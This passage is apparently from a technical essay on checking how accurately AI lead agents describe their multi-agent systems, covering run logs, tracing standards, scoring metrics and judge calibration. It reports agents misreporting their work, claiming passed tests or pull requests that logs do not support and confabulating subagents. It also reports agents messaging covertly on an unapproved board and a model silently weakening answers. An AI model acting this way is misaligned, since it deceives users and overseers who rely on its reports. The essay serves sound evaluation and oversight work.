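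We would expect this pattern if models learn their names as they learn other facts. Most of a model's training text dates from before its release and mentions older, better-known models far more often than the model itself. Unless the developer adds the right name in later training or in the instructions, the name of a better-known model is a reasonable guess. A developer could presumably train the same network to give a different name and change little else about it. So, as with Lindsey's example of the transformer, even a correct answer is usually no evidence that the model has examined itself.

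### What carries over to a system of agents

Subagents and routers are outside the network, so even perfect introspection would not reveal them, and these experiments can't show how well a lead agent will describe its system. They do show ways a fluent description can be wrong. Descriptions of external facts may be wrong in the same ways, although no one seems to have tested this for agent systems.

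The apple problem could arise if compaction removed the launch record but left a sentence mentioning that "the subagents" had reported back. The lead would have evidence that other agents ran, but not which ones. If it behaves like Qwen, it will correctly report that there were several and then make up the roles of a typical team, probably including a reviewer. Because a user could confirm the first part, the invented part would be more believable. A test that uses only typical teams would not separate knowledge from guessing, because typical guesses would often be right. Atkinson and colleagues' use of random weights is a good model for avoiding this.

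Ferrara's results are a reason not to infer too much from a wrong answer. A lead agent that miscounts its agents may have had the launches in its context, and even represented them internally, without using them in its reply. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" in every trial, which would look like knowledge to someone who asked only about systems without a router. Recording an agent's stated confidence along with its answer may be useful, though the evidence that confidence adds information comes mainly from one small model.

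Singh and colleagues' classifier suggests another check, which is to give a second model the lead's complete context and ask it to describe the system. If its description is as accurate as the lead's, reading the context is enough to explain what the lead got right. If it is more accurate, the lead missed something in its context.

Introspection might still help a model recognise that some text in a conversation is not its own, for instance after a router has switched models halfway through. Lindsey inserted a word into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. It tended to answer no, but tended to answer yes if he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended partly on its own earlier state.

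A user can also ask the lead agent "how do you know?" The lead may have based "a reviewer checked the test" on a launch, a tool description or a guess. Which one it used is a fact about its own processing that the user would very much like to know, but the lead's answer would be another self-report. If the answer is that it counted the launches, the user can check the launches but not whether the lead counted them.

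## Establishing what the system actually consisted of

Checking the launches requires a record that no agent wrote. Someone who controls the harness can make one, but a customer of a hosted product usually has to rely on indirect evidence such as labels and bills.

### Making a run record

The harness should log each time an agent starts, sends a message or calls a tool. It should also give each agent run its own ID and store the ID of its *parent*, the run that launched it. In its guide to monitoring agents, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) recommends that the harness save this link at launch and keep each subagent's steps separate from its parent's. Anyone who works out the links afterwards has to guess from the timing, which fails when two agents start together.

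Here is a shortened record for the charting example, with invented times. Each line covers one operation from start to finish. The record omits the searchers' web searches and every model call except the last.

| Line | Operation | ID | Parent | Seconds | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run lead | A1 | none | 0–84 | large | Answer to user |
| 2 | Run searcher | A2 | A1 | 4–31 | small | Report to A1 |
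| 3 | Run searcher | A3 | A1 | 4–38 | small | Report to A1 |
| 4 | Run coder | A4 | A1 | 5–70 | large | Report to A1 |
| 5 | Call tool: speed test | T1 | A4 | 22–61 | none | Finished without error |
| 6 | Call model: final answer | M1 | A1 | 72–84 | large | Text of the answer |

A short program can turn this into a graph:

1. Draw a node for every line that runs an agent.
2. Draw a launch arrow from each agent's parent to the agent.
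3. Draw a message arrow from sender to recipient for every message.

```
lead (A1)
├── searcher (A2)   reports to A1
├── searcher (A3)   reports to A1
└── coder (A4)      reports to A1
```

The graph has four agents and no reviewer. The record also shows that line 5 is the only speed test, a point on which the lead could only repeat the coder's report. If the coder had launched a subagent, the record would have another line with A4 as the parent, and the graph would have five agents.

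Launch arrows always form a tree because every agent except the lead has exactly one parent. Message arrows can form other patterns because agents may also write to agents that didn't launch them, as teammates can in a Claude Code team. Two runs with the same tree can therefore have very different patterns of messages. If the lead says that the searchers compared notes, only the message arrows can show whether they did.

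Two checks help find gaps in the record. Every parent ID should belong to a recorded run, and every launch call an agent made should match a run that started. Without the second check, a subagent whose lines were all missing would go unnoticed.

Parts of the log are still the agents' own words. If the coder's report contains "test reviewed", the log shows that the coder wrote this, not that a review took place. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a log into a step-by-step report, separating what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. The program counts a requirement as met only if it can cite a supporting entry in the log. Human and automated judges rated explanations based on these reports as more faithful than those from a model given only the log and a request to explain it. Letting a model summarise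 the log can therefore bring back some of the errors that the log was meant to catch. The graph can be built from the IDs alone, without a model.

### What the tracing standards cover

Developers can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Most tools for monitoring agents build on it. In OpenTelemetry, the record of a whole run is a *trace*, and each operation within it is a *span*, which has a start, an end and usually a parent. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives separate names to running an agent ("invoke_agent"), calling a tool ("execute_tool") and calling a model ("chat"), so the six lines above would translate almost directly. A later version adds a span for workflows, which suits systems where a script coordinates the agents.

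The conventions also have one field for the model the software requested and another for the model that generated the response. Comparing the two can reveal a router or a fallback, but the second field is only recommended, so a valid trace may lack it.

The agent ID can also be misleading. OpenTelemetry's example of an agent ID is the ID of a stored assistant, which can run many times. If both searchers in the charting example came from one definition, they could share an agent ID, and a program that counted distinct IDs would find three agents. The program should count runs instead.

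Products differ in how much telemetry they export. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* reports that GitHub's Copilot in the editor VS Code exports full traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports both, with traces in beta. By default, the exported data leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they may be sensitive. With these defaults, a tester can count the agents but can't check what the lead agent asked each one to do.

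The record often stops where a tool runs on another company's server. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside software. According to AAIF, the July 2026 version of MCP standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace IDs, so a trace can continue through the tool's server and whatever that server calls. This works only if the other company records its part of the trace and shares it.

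The agent conventions still have "Development" status, so names can change between versions. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, warns that two teams can produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what counts as a model call. The standard leaves that decision to whoever writes the harness.

### What to count

A tester should decide before the run whether a question concerns the configured or the executed structure, and keep a record of both. For the configured structure, that means saving the agent definitions and permitted models as the harness loaded them. AAIF also suggests a "context receipt" for each run, which lists the version of the instructions, the tool descriptions and the documents that entered the context. With the lead's receipt, a tester can use the route test to check whether the lead could have known the answer.

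Retries and copies also need a rule. Most cases depend on whether a new context starts and whether the model in it runs its own loop.

| Event | Another agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harness resends a failed model call | No | The context stays the same |
| The harness replaces a crashed coder with a fresh one | Yes | The new coder starts its own context |
| The lead gives an idle teammate a second task | No | The teammate's context continues |
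| An agent forks | Yes | The copy has its own context from then on |
| A tool has a model summarise one page | No | The model makes no further decisions or tool calls |
| A tool has a model search, read and choose what to search next | Yes | That model runs a loop of its own |
| A safety classifier checks the request | No | It doesn't work on the task |

Other counting rules are defensible. If the first coder crashed and a second one finished the test, five agents ran but only four did useful work, and a user who asks for the number of agents could reasonably mean either. The tester can report both numbers, but has to specify which one the model should give, because otherwise an apparent error may be a difference in counting.

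The hardest case in practice is a tool that runs its own agent loop. The lead agent gets only a tool name and a result, as it would with a calculator, so it cannot tell that another agent did the work. The run record should include that agent, but treating the lead's omission as confabulation would be unfair.

### Why setup files are not enough

Logging takes more work than reading the developer's files, but the files give only the configured structure, which in the charting example includes a reviewer that never ran. The files can also be wrong about which agents can communicate with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examines a hacking incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating through a shared message board that nobody had approved.

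Like the setup files, a log of only the official message channel would miss communication through other routes. The harness should also record which files each agent reads and writes and which network addresses it contacts. If one agent writes a file and another later reads it, information may have passed between them, and the graph should have a message arrow from the first to the second. The log should be stored where the agents can't alter it.

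### Hosted products, where the user has no logs

A chat service's customer sees an answer and perhaps a label, while the provider holds the run record. Four kinds of evidence can partly replace that record. They are ranked below by how useful they are for determining what ran on a particular message.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usage figures by model | Which models did billable work | Two agents on one model can look like one; the figures may cover many messages |
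| 2 | Network data | The model name that the server attached to a reply | The name may be internal, or may be the requested model |
| 3 | Interface labels | What the product displays about a reply or its agents | The label may only repeat the user's selection |
| 4 | Provider documentation | What the setup allows | It can't show what happened on one message |

For the configured structure, documentation moves to the top of the ranking, because only the provider knows every model and agent that the product can use. The ranking also assumes a typical version of each kind of evidence, so particular items can rank differently. For example, a label that the provider attaches after the answer is better evidence than a network field of unknown meaning.

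The table omits the model's own answer because that answer is what we are testing. Users do treat it as evidence, however. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity had selected Claude Opus, but the model called itself Claude Sonnet 4. The user then asked Claude on Anthropic's website, where it called itself Sonnet 4.5. That answer came from a different product, so it couldn't show which model Antigravity was running. Another user pointed out that Anthropic's website gives the model its name in its instructions, which is a likelier explanation than a secret substitution.

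### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could move a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a reasoning model or GPT-5. In the statement Willison reproduces, Turley said that the router works message by message and that a switch is temporary. Those two details weaken his assurance that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

Suppose a user has chosen GPT-4o and writes about a bereavement, and the router sends that message to GPT-5. The user notices a change in tone and asks "Which model are you?" Because this new message is unemotional, the router may leave it with GPT-4o. The reply "GPT-4o" would then be correct for the question but wrong for the message about the bereavement, so ChatGPT could answer as promised every time and still leave the user with a false belief.

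Some users instead looked at network data, which ChatGPT's server sends to the browser along with the text. Software writes the model name in that data, and the name can belong to a particular reply, including an earlier one, so it is better evidence than an answer from whichever model is active later. But the name might only repeat which model was selected, which isn't necessarily the model that ran.

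A user can test the field by keeping the same model selected and sending a series of ordinary and emotional messages. If the name in the field changes with the topic, the field responds to routing. If it never changes, either the router didn't redirect any of the messages or the field only repeats the selection, and the user can't tell which.

Turley's statement was still the best evidence of the router's existence and purpose. Network data could suggest that a different model had answered, but not why.

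### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for risky topics such as cyberattacks. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

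That promise did not cover every safeguard. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Fable wrote these answers itself, with no other model involved, so "I am Claude Fable 5" would have been correct but left out what the user most needed to know. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The system card (Anthropic, 2026) now describes a fallback to an Opus model for these requests as well.

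The evidence that can show which model replied depends on where the customer uses it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's own apps show a notice when the model switches and label the reply with the name of the model that answered. This is an unusually good interface label, and the specific Opus model it names matters because flagged biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers that flag requests also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

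The coding tool Cursor displayed the wrong model label when Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. A reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, apparently from Cursor's staff, explained that the switch happens inside Anthropic's service and that the request still appears as Fable 5. Opus 4.8 showed up only in the usage or billing breakdown. This case is the main reason to rank usage figures above labels.

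Developers who call the model directly get more detail, but some of the signs are still incomplete. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the response names the model that eventually answered and normally contains a marker where the switch took place. After a fallback, however, later messages in the conversation can go straight to Opus without a marker. If a classifier interrupts a streamed reply, Opus continues from Fable's unfinished text, and the model field names only Opus even though Fable produced the first part. Bricken and colleagues recommend the usage record, which lists each model's attempts separately, as the reliable check in every case.

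They also note that when several agents share a session, only the agent whose request the classifier blocked changes model. If all four agents in the charting example ran on Fable and one searcher opened a page of exploit code, that searcher might finish on Opus while the others stayed on Fable. The setup file would then be wrong about that searcher, and the lead might not know.

Professional testers also had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each fallback to another model in a separate log event and not in the answer. The company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, and the rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. An average for all sessions is therefore a poor guide to how often fallbacks happen in any one user's work.

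The effect on a score can be large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% with Opus's answers included and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Opus's answers accounted for about 38 percentage points of the higher score. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, now separately records which model was requested and which model answered.

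### Grok 4.20's four agents

xAI's Grok 4.20 became known for a team of four agents. Coverage of the model called them Grok, Harper, Benjamin and Lucas and gave each a speciality. That account combines a number, a set of names and a division of labour, and the evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others.

xAI's developer documentation supports the general arrangement of parallel agents under a leader, but four names can't cover its 16-agent setting. A user should treat a name or speciality as official only if xAI itself uses it, in a statement, in documentation or in the product's interface. Ten articles that repeat one another still amount to one source.

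A reply in which Grok lists the four names adds even less. The model may have got them from its instructions, a web search or articles in its training data. If they came from its instructions, the reply does reveal something about how xAI set up the system. But one instance of the model can write the lines of four characters, so even an exact list of names isn't evidence that four agents worked on the question.

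By default, xAI returns only the leader's output, so a user who asks what Harper contributed to a particular reply will probably get a fluent account but have no record to compare it with. The number of agents can be checked against the setting, at least by a developer who chose it, but the answer key should list each agent's work as "unknown".

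## Turning a description into a score

To score a description, a tester has to put it in the same form as the run record. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the structure of a system as a graph G = (A, E), where A is the set of agents and E is the set of communication channels, each an ordered pair of agents. The record of the charting run gives one such graph. The tester builds a second from the model's description and compares the two.

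Wang and colleagues allow only graphs without loops, because each agent in their systems passes its work forward. A subagent that reports back to the lead would create a loop, so the scoring below counts each launch and the resulting report as one connection. The real graph then has three connections among a lead, two searchers and a coder.

Suppose the lead reports that it launched one searcher, one coder and one reviewer during the run, and that the coder passed its work to the reviewer.

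### Asking for the description

An open question such as "How did you produce this answer?" gets the kind of reply an ordinary user would see, but that reply is hard to score. If it doesn't mention the second searcher, the lead may have lost track of that agent or omitted it as unimportant.

Omissions of the second kind are common. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks. The agents got 93.6% right when asked directly. A separate model that read only the agents' routine reports got 52.0%, but the same model got 92.7% with the full record, so the reports, not the reader, explain the low score. A fact missing from an open answer is therefore poor evidence that the agent didn't know it.

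In a closed question, the tester asks the model for a list with one line per agent, giving its role, its task, who launched it and whom it sent work to. The tester should specify that the question is about this run, say whether to include the lead, and allow "unknown" in every field. The form itself can suggest answers. A form with three numbered lines tends to produce a list of three agents, and a box marked "reviewer" suggests that there was one. The tester can check for this by changing the layout and asking about the same run again. If the model lists a different number of agents, some of the answer is coming from the form.

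Both kinds of question are worth asking, but not in the same conversation, where the second answer may just repeat the first. Xu and colleagues avoid this by asking their direct questions in isolated copies of the session.

### Splitting it into claims

Each filled-in field of a closed form is already a claim, but free text has to be split into claims before it can be scored. For example, the sentence "My searcher looked up both libraries, and a reviewer checked the coder's speed test" contains claims about three agents and what each of them did, some true and others false.

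*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) splits a sentence wherever one part could be right and another wrong, and keeps every number and negation. *CREDENCE* (2026) also requires that the resulting list of claims cover the whole sentence and contain no near-duplicates. Otherwise, if a lead agent mentions a nonexistent reviewer three times, that one mistake could be counted as three.

The splitter can also add information that is not in the original text. *TriQua* (2026) reports that one existing method sometimes did this. In the example, "a reviewer checked the coder's speed test" could turn into "the coder sent its test to the reviewer", though the lead might have passed the test along itself. The tester would then mark the lead down for a connection that the splitter made up. To catch this, someone has to compare a sample of the claims with the original text. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*,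 Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) did this kind of check on a model that extracted agents' stated plans, and found that 33 of 171 extracted items were not in the text.

Denials also count as claims to be scored. "No reviewer ran" is true if the record contains no reviewer, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich score denials this way. A scorer that looks only for agents the model named would give no credit for a correct denial, even though in the charting run that may be the most useful thing the lead could tell the user.

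### Matching reported agents to real ones

The lead's "searcher" plainly corresponds to one of the two real searchers, but "research assistant" would be less clear. Matching by name is quick and needs no judgement, but it counts an unusual name as two errors, a missing agent and an invented one. Matching by function avoids this and focuses on what an agent did, which is usually what the user wants to know. However, matching by function needs rules for unclear cases. For example, if the lead mentions "a tester that ran and double-checked the benchmark", the tester could be the coder or a reviewer. The coder made the only speed-test call in the record, so the tester is the coder, and the double-check becomes a separate claim about the coder.

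Software often matches by similarity of wording, which can penalize correct paraphrases. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword some of the steps in workflows, which are graphs of steps described in ordinary language, without changing the steps' meaning or connections. Every reworded workflow should have scored 1, but the graph score fell below 1 for about 20% of them when the model had reworded a tenth of the steps, and for 59% when it had reworded half. The scorer treated two steps as the same only if their similarity was above 0.8, and many paraphrases fell short. A tester can run the same check by rewording a correct description of an agent system. If the score drops, the matching is at fault. For a system with four kinds of subagent, a short list of accepted synonyms, written before anyone sees the answers, probably works better than a similarity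 threshold.

Each reported agent should match at most one real agent, and each real agent at most one reported agent. Without that rule, the one searcher the lead reported could match both real searchers, and the score would not show that the lead had missed one. If a lead writes "my searchers" without a number, the tester should record the role as correct and the count as unspecified, rather than guess that the lead meant two.

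### Computing the scores

Let *r* be the number of reported items, *a* the number of actual items and *m* the number that match. The basic scores are:

- Count error = *r* − *a*
- Precision = *m* / *r*, the share of reported items that are real
- Recall = *m* / *a*, the share of real items that the model reported
- F1 = 2*m* / (*r* + *a*), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

The same formulas work for agents and for connections. A connection matches only if the agents at both ends match.

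| | Reported | Actual | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Connections | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The lead reported three subagents and three ran, so the count error is zero. A tester who checked only the count would give this description full marks, even though the lead left out a searcher and invented a reviewer, two mistakes that cancel in the count. An answer of "three writers" would also have a count error of zero, but it would score zero on F1. Errors can also cancel across runs. If a model reports one agent too many in half the runs and one too few in the rest, its average error is zero, so a tester should average the absolute errors as well as the signed ones.

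Including the lead agent would raise the F1 for agents from 0.67 to 0.75, because the lead nearly always reports its own existence correctly. Leaving it out gives a better measure of how well the model describes the rest of the system, but F1 is then 0/0 when the model correctly describes a run with no subagents. Many products have only one agent, so the tester needs a rule for this case, such as counting it as 1.

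The F1 for connections is lower partly because the reviewer the lead invented counts as one wrong agent and two wrong connections. *RobustFlow* (2025) compares connections only among the items that matched, which here are the lead, one searcher and the coder. The lead described both connections among them correctly, so its score on that measure is perfect. Reporting both figures shows that the lead was wrong about which agents took part but made no separate errors about how they were connected.

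### Edit distance

*Graph edit distance* combines differences in agents and connections into one number. It is the smallest total weight of the changes that turn one graph into the other. If every change has a weight of 1, the distance here is 2, from relabeling the reviewer as a searcher and deleting the connection between the coder and that agent.

The distance depends heavily on what counts as one change. If relabelling isn't allowed, the tester has to delete the reviewer and its two connections, then add a searcher and its connection, so the distance is 5. Calling the reviewer a mislabelled searcher is generous, since the two do different work. Matejczyk and Aparício (2026), in *A Metric for Semantic Graph Matching of No-Code Workflows*, weight each substitution by how different the two items are, and fix all the weights before comparing any graphs. In their view, changing a weight afterwards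 creates a different measure.

To find the smallest distance, the program has to try different ways of pairing the agents. With three subagents on each side there are only six complete pairings, but the number grows quickly as subagents are added. For large graphs, Matejczyk and Aparício use a faster method that can overestimate the distance, and they keep its results separate from the exact ones.

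Wang and colleagues divide the distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. In the example, the largest possible distance is 15 changes, enough to delete all four real agents and their three connections, then add the four reported agents and their four connections. The similarity is 1 − 2/15, or 0.87. That score suggests a good description, even though the description given to the user included a check that never took place.

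Wang and colleagues used this similarity to score connections and F1 to score the number of agents. They report that their extraction test recovered system architecture with about 92% success in most cases. The result shows that agents can pass details of their system to the final output. It doesn't show that ordinary descriptions are accurate, because the researchers designed their inputs to extract those details and used their own software to assemble the replies into a graph, whereas someone who asks the lead a plain question does neither.

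### Scoring against the setup instead

The same description scores differently against the configured structure, which allows any number of searchers, coders, reviewers and writers, each connected only to the lead. This structure has four kinds of agent but no correct total number of agents. The description reports three kinds, all of which exist, and misses the fourth. Three of its four reported connections are allowed, and it misses one of the four allowed connections.

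| | Against what ran | Against the setup |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for agents or kinds | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| F1 for connections | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Edit distance, relabelling allowed | 2 | 3 |
| Edit distance, no relabelling | 5 | 3 |

The description has a higher F1 score against the setup than against the run. We would expect this if the lead had answered from its tool descriptions rather than its launches, but one answer can't establish that it did. By edit distance, the description is closer to the run if relabelling is allowed and closer to the setup if it isn't. A tester who saw the answers before deciding whether to allow relabelling could therefore support either conclusion.

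Kanda and colleagues found that no single measure caught every kind of fault in their workflows. For agent systems, the most informative set of measures is probably the count error, precision and recall for agents, and precision and recall for connections, each reported separately. Precision falls when the model lists agents that don't exist and recall falls when it omits real ones, so an average of the two doesn't show which error occurred.

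### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Suppose two models each answer ten questions about their systems. One gets seven right and three wrong. The other gets six right and answers "I don't know" to four. The first model scores higher on plain accuracy, 70% to 60%, even though the second gave no wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this kind of scoring teaches models to guess, because a guess might earn a point and admitting ignorance never does. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

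A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With *L* = 4, the value in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The two models above would score 4 and 6 points with *L* = 1, and −5 and 6 with *L* = 4.

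Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model about the penalty, because a model can't take an undisclosed penalty into account. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* keeps the rule hidden to measure how often products decline to answer in normal use. The two approaches measure different things, and users of agent systems don't normally state a penalty. Disclosing the penalty also doesn't eliminate overconfidence. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models told of penalties of 3 or 9 points still scored below zero on SimpleQA, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

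Whatever penalty the tester chooses, the results should separately give the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. EvoTrustRAG leaves abstentions out of its error rate and reports them as reduced coverage. That works as long as readers see both figures, because a model that answers only one easy question can have an error rate of zero.

"I don't know" is the correct reply to questions that fail the route test, such as whether a router chose the model. The tester should mark these questions in advance and score them separately. Otherwise lucky guesses raise the measured accuracy, and correct "I don't know" replies look evasive.

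When scoring the list of agents, the tester should also distinguish a partial "I don't know" from a false claim that the list is complete. Suppose three agents ran and the lead lists two of them, a searcher and a coder. Its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.67, whether it adds that it can't tell if others ran or states that there were no others. The two answers therefore have the same F1, although only the second makes a false claim.

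### Checking the scorer

If the model fills in a closed form, a short program with a list of synonyms can do nearly all of the scoring. A person or a model has to judge free text, and the tester has to show that those judgments are consistent. To do this, two people usually score the same sample independently, following written rules and without knowing which model produced each description.

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two coders gave the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects it for chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives the formula as κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>), where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

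When one label is rare, kappa can be near zero even though coders agree on most items. If two coders each mark four of 100 claims as false, with no overlap, they agree on 92 claims. Expected agreement is 0.96² + 0.04², or about 0.923, so kappa is about −0.04. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels with a kappa of only 0.067, for the same reason. That study adds an adjusted kappa called PABAK, which for two labels is 2P<sub>o</sub> − 1, where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops ordinary kappa for such data.

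The two coders above did not agree on a single false claim, and false claims, such as the one about the reviewer, are what the tester most wants to find. The low kappa correctly indicates this problem, even though PABAK would be a respectable 0.84. The remedy is to include more false claims in the sample and report agreement on them separately.

Model judges need the same check against human coders, and they are often too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found their judge so much more lenient towards agents than a human coder that they drew no conclusions from one of their measures. Vineis and colleagues compared a judge with a human rater on explanations of what agents had done. Of the explanations that a model had written directly from the log, the human rated 22% positively overall and the judge 83%. Across all types of explanation, the judge caught only 11 of the 33 that the human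 rated negatively overall. It did much better on faithfulness when it could compare the explanation with a structured report of the run, catching 14 of the 16 that the human considered unfaithful, but it also rejected about 20 that the human had accepted.

These results suggest giving the judge a short, reliable record and a narrow question. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the judge sees the agent's finished work and a software-made list of the files that reached the agent's context, but not the agent's transcript. It is uncertain whether an agent's own words sway a judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) showed three judges a code change with either the agent's message about it or an unrelated message by the same agent. The real message did not detectably increase wrongful acceptance for any of the judges. This result may not carry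 over to descriptions of a system, because the judges could inspect the code themselves.

A judge can agree with people overall and still be too lenient, so the tester should measure two rates on a sample that people have labelled. *Sensitivity* is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of false claims that it accepts. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, consider the false-pass rate more important than overall agreement, because a false pass lets a failure go unnoticed. Their two sets of judging instructions did not differ significantly in agreement, but had false-pass rates of 17.3% and 11.5%. This gap comes from only three cases, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence that one set is better.

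The two rates also allow a correction:

True share = (accepted share − false-pass rate) / (sensitivity − false-pass rate)

If a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and accepts 73% of a model's claims, about 60% of those claims are true. Correcting for the judge's errors in this way becomes unreliable when the judge accepts false claims almost as often as true ones. With rates of 95% and 85%, a 2-point change in the accepted share would move the estimate by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem and against assuming that a judge makes the same errors with every model. A tester who compares two lead agents should measure the judge's error rates on descriptions from each.

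*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses agreement among people as the standard for how good a judge has to be. It compares its judge's kappa with the ten kappas from pairs of five human experts. If people can't agree on whether "tester" means the coder, the matching rules need fixing before disagreements can be counted as the judge's errors.

Software can prevent some false passes. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a judge that finds a rule in an agent's files must quote the passage, and a program cancels the finding if the files don't contain the quotation word for word. For agent systems, the program could require the judge to give the run ID of every agent it credits. The judge could cite A4 for the coder, but the record has no ID for a reviewer, so the program would reject that match even if the lead's account was convincing.

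## How well agents' accounts of their work match the logs

Nobody has yet compared agents' descriptions of their systems with run records on a large scale. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare coding agents' final messages with logs of what the agents did. These studies mostly cover actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and include little about which agents ran. But launching a subagent is also a logged action, so an agent that misreports its tests could misreport its launches in the same ways.

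### Plan, log and report in 5,851 coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of them took place in Claude Code. The researchers compared up to three records of each session: the agent's stated plan, the harness's log of the agent's tool calls, and the agent's final message to the user.

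To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers turned all three records into sequences of actions, each classed as one of six types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, orchestrating or other. A language model split most of the prose into single items, and a program assigned each item a type based on its wording.

On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. This figure mainly reflects how short the messages were. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a message with four claims can't cover more than 7% of a log with 59 actions, even if every claim is true. If the coder in the charting example had run the speed test in ten separate calls and accurately said so, the report would have counted as covering only one of them.

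Another test measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the final message. A language model saw only that message and listed the types of action it implied. It was told not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. Compared with the log, these lists had an average F1 of 0.20. Length limits this score too, since a reader who infers four actions, all of them correct, scores only 0.13 against a log of 59. The low average therefore shows that final messages leave out most of the work, but not that what they do report is wrong.

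Of the claims in the messages, 62.7% described an action, 32.0% described an outcome, such as "all tests pass", and only 5.3% were about something the agent had not done. An agent is therefore unlikely to mention that no reviewer ran unless the user asks.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich were less successful at measuring how many claims were false. A program checked claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the others. When the researchers coded 99 of the model's cases by hand, they found support in the log for 36% of the claims, while the model had found it for 67%. Agreement between the two sets of judgments was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185. The researchers used the model's verdicts in estimating that 35.3% of all claims lacked support, but they consider that estimate too low and don't rely on it. The hand-coded sample isn't a basis for a better estimate,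 because the researchers drew it only from claims the program couldn't match and selected cases to cover each of the model's verdicts.

Some agents in the sample made claims that their logs did not support. One reported that all tests had passed, although every command it had run was a text search. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but its log contained only commands that inspected an automated test run and read files.

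### Reports that lean toward the plan

An agent's report can also match its plan more closely than its actions. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first calculated each agent's *divergence* from its plan, which is the share of planned steps that don't appear in the log in the planned order. Divergence averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log.

They then calculated a *repair index*, the share of the report's steps found in order in the plan minus the share found in order in the log. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan. Across 2,327 sessions, the median was zero and 38.7% of reports had a positive index, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the greatest divergence, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work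 the agent had done.

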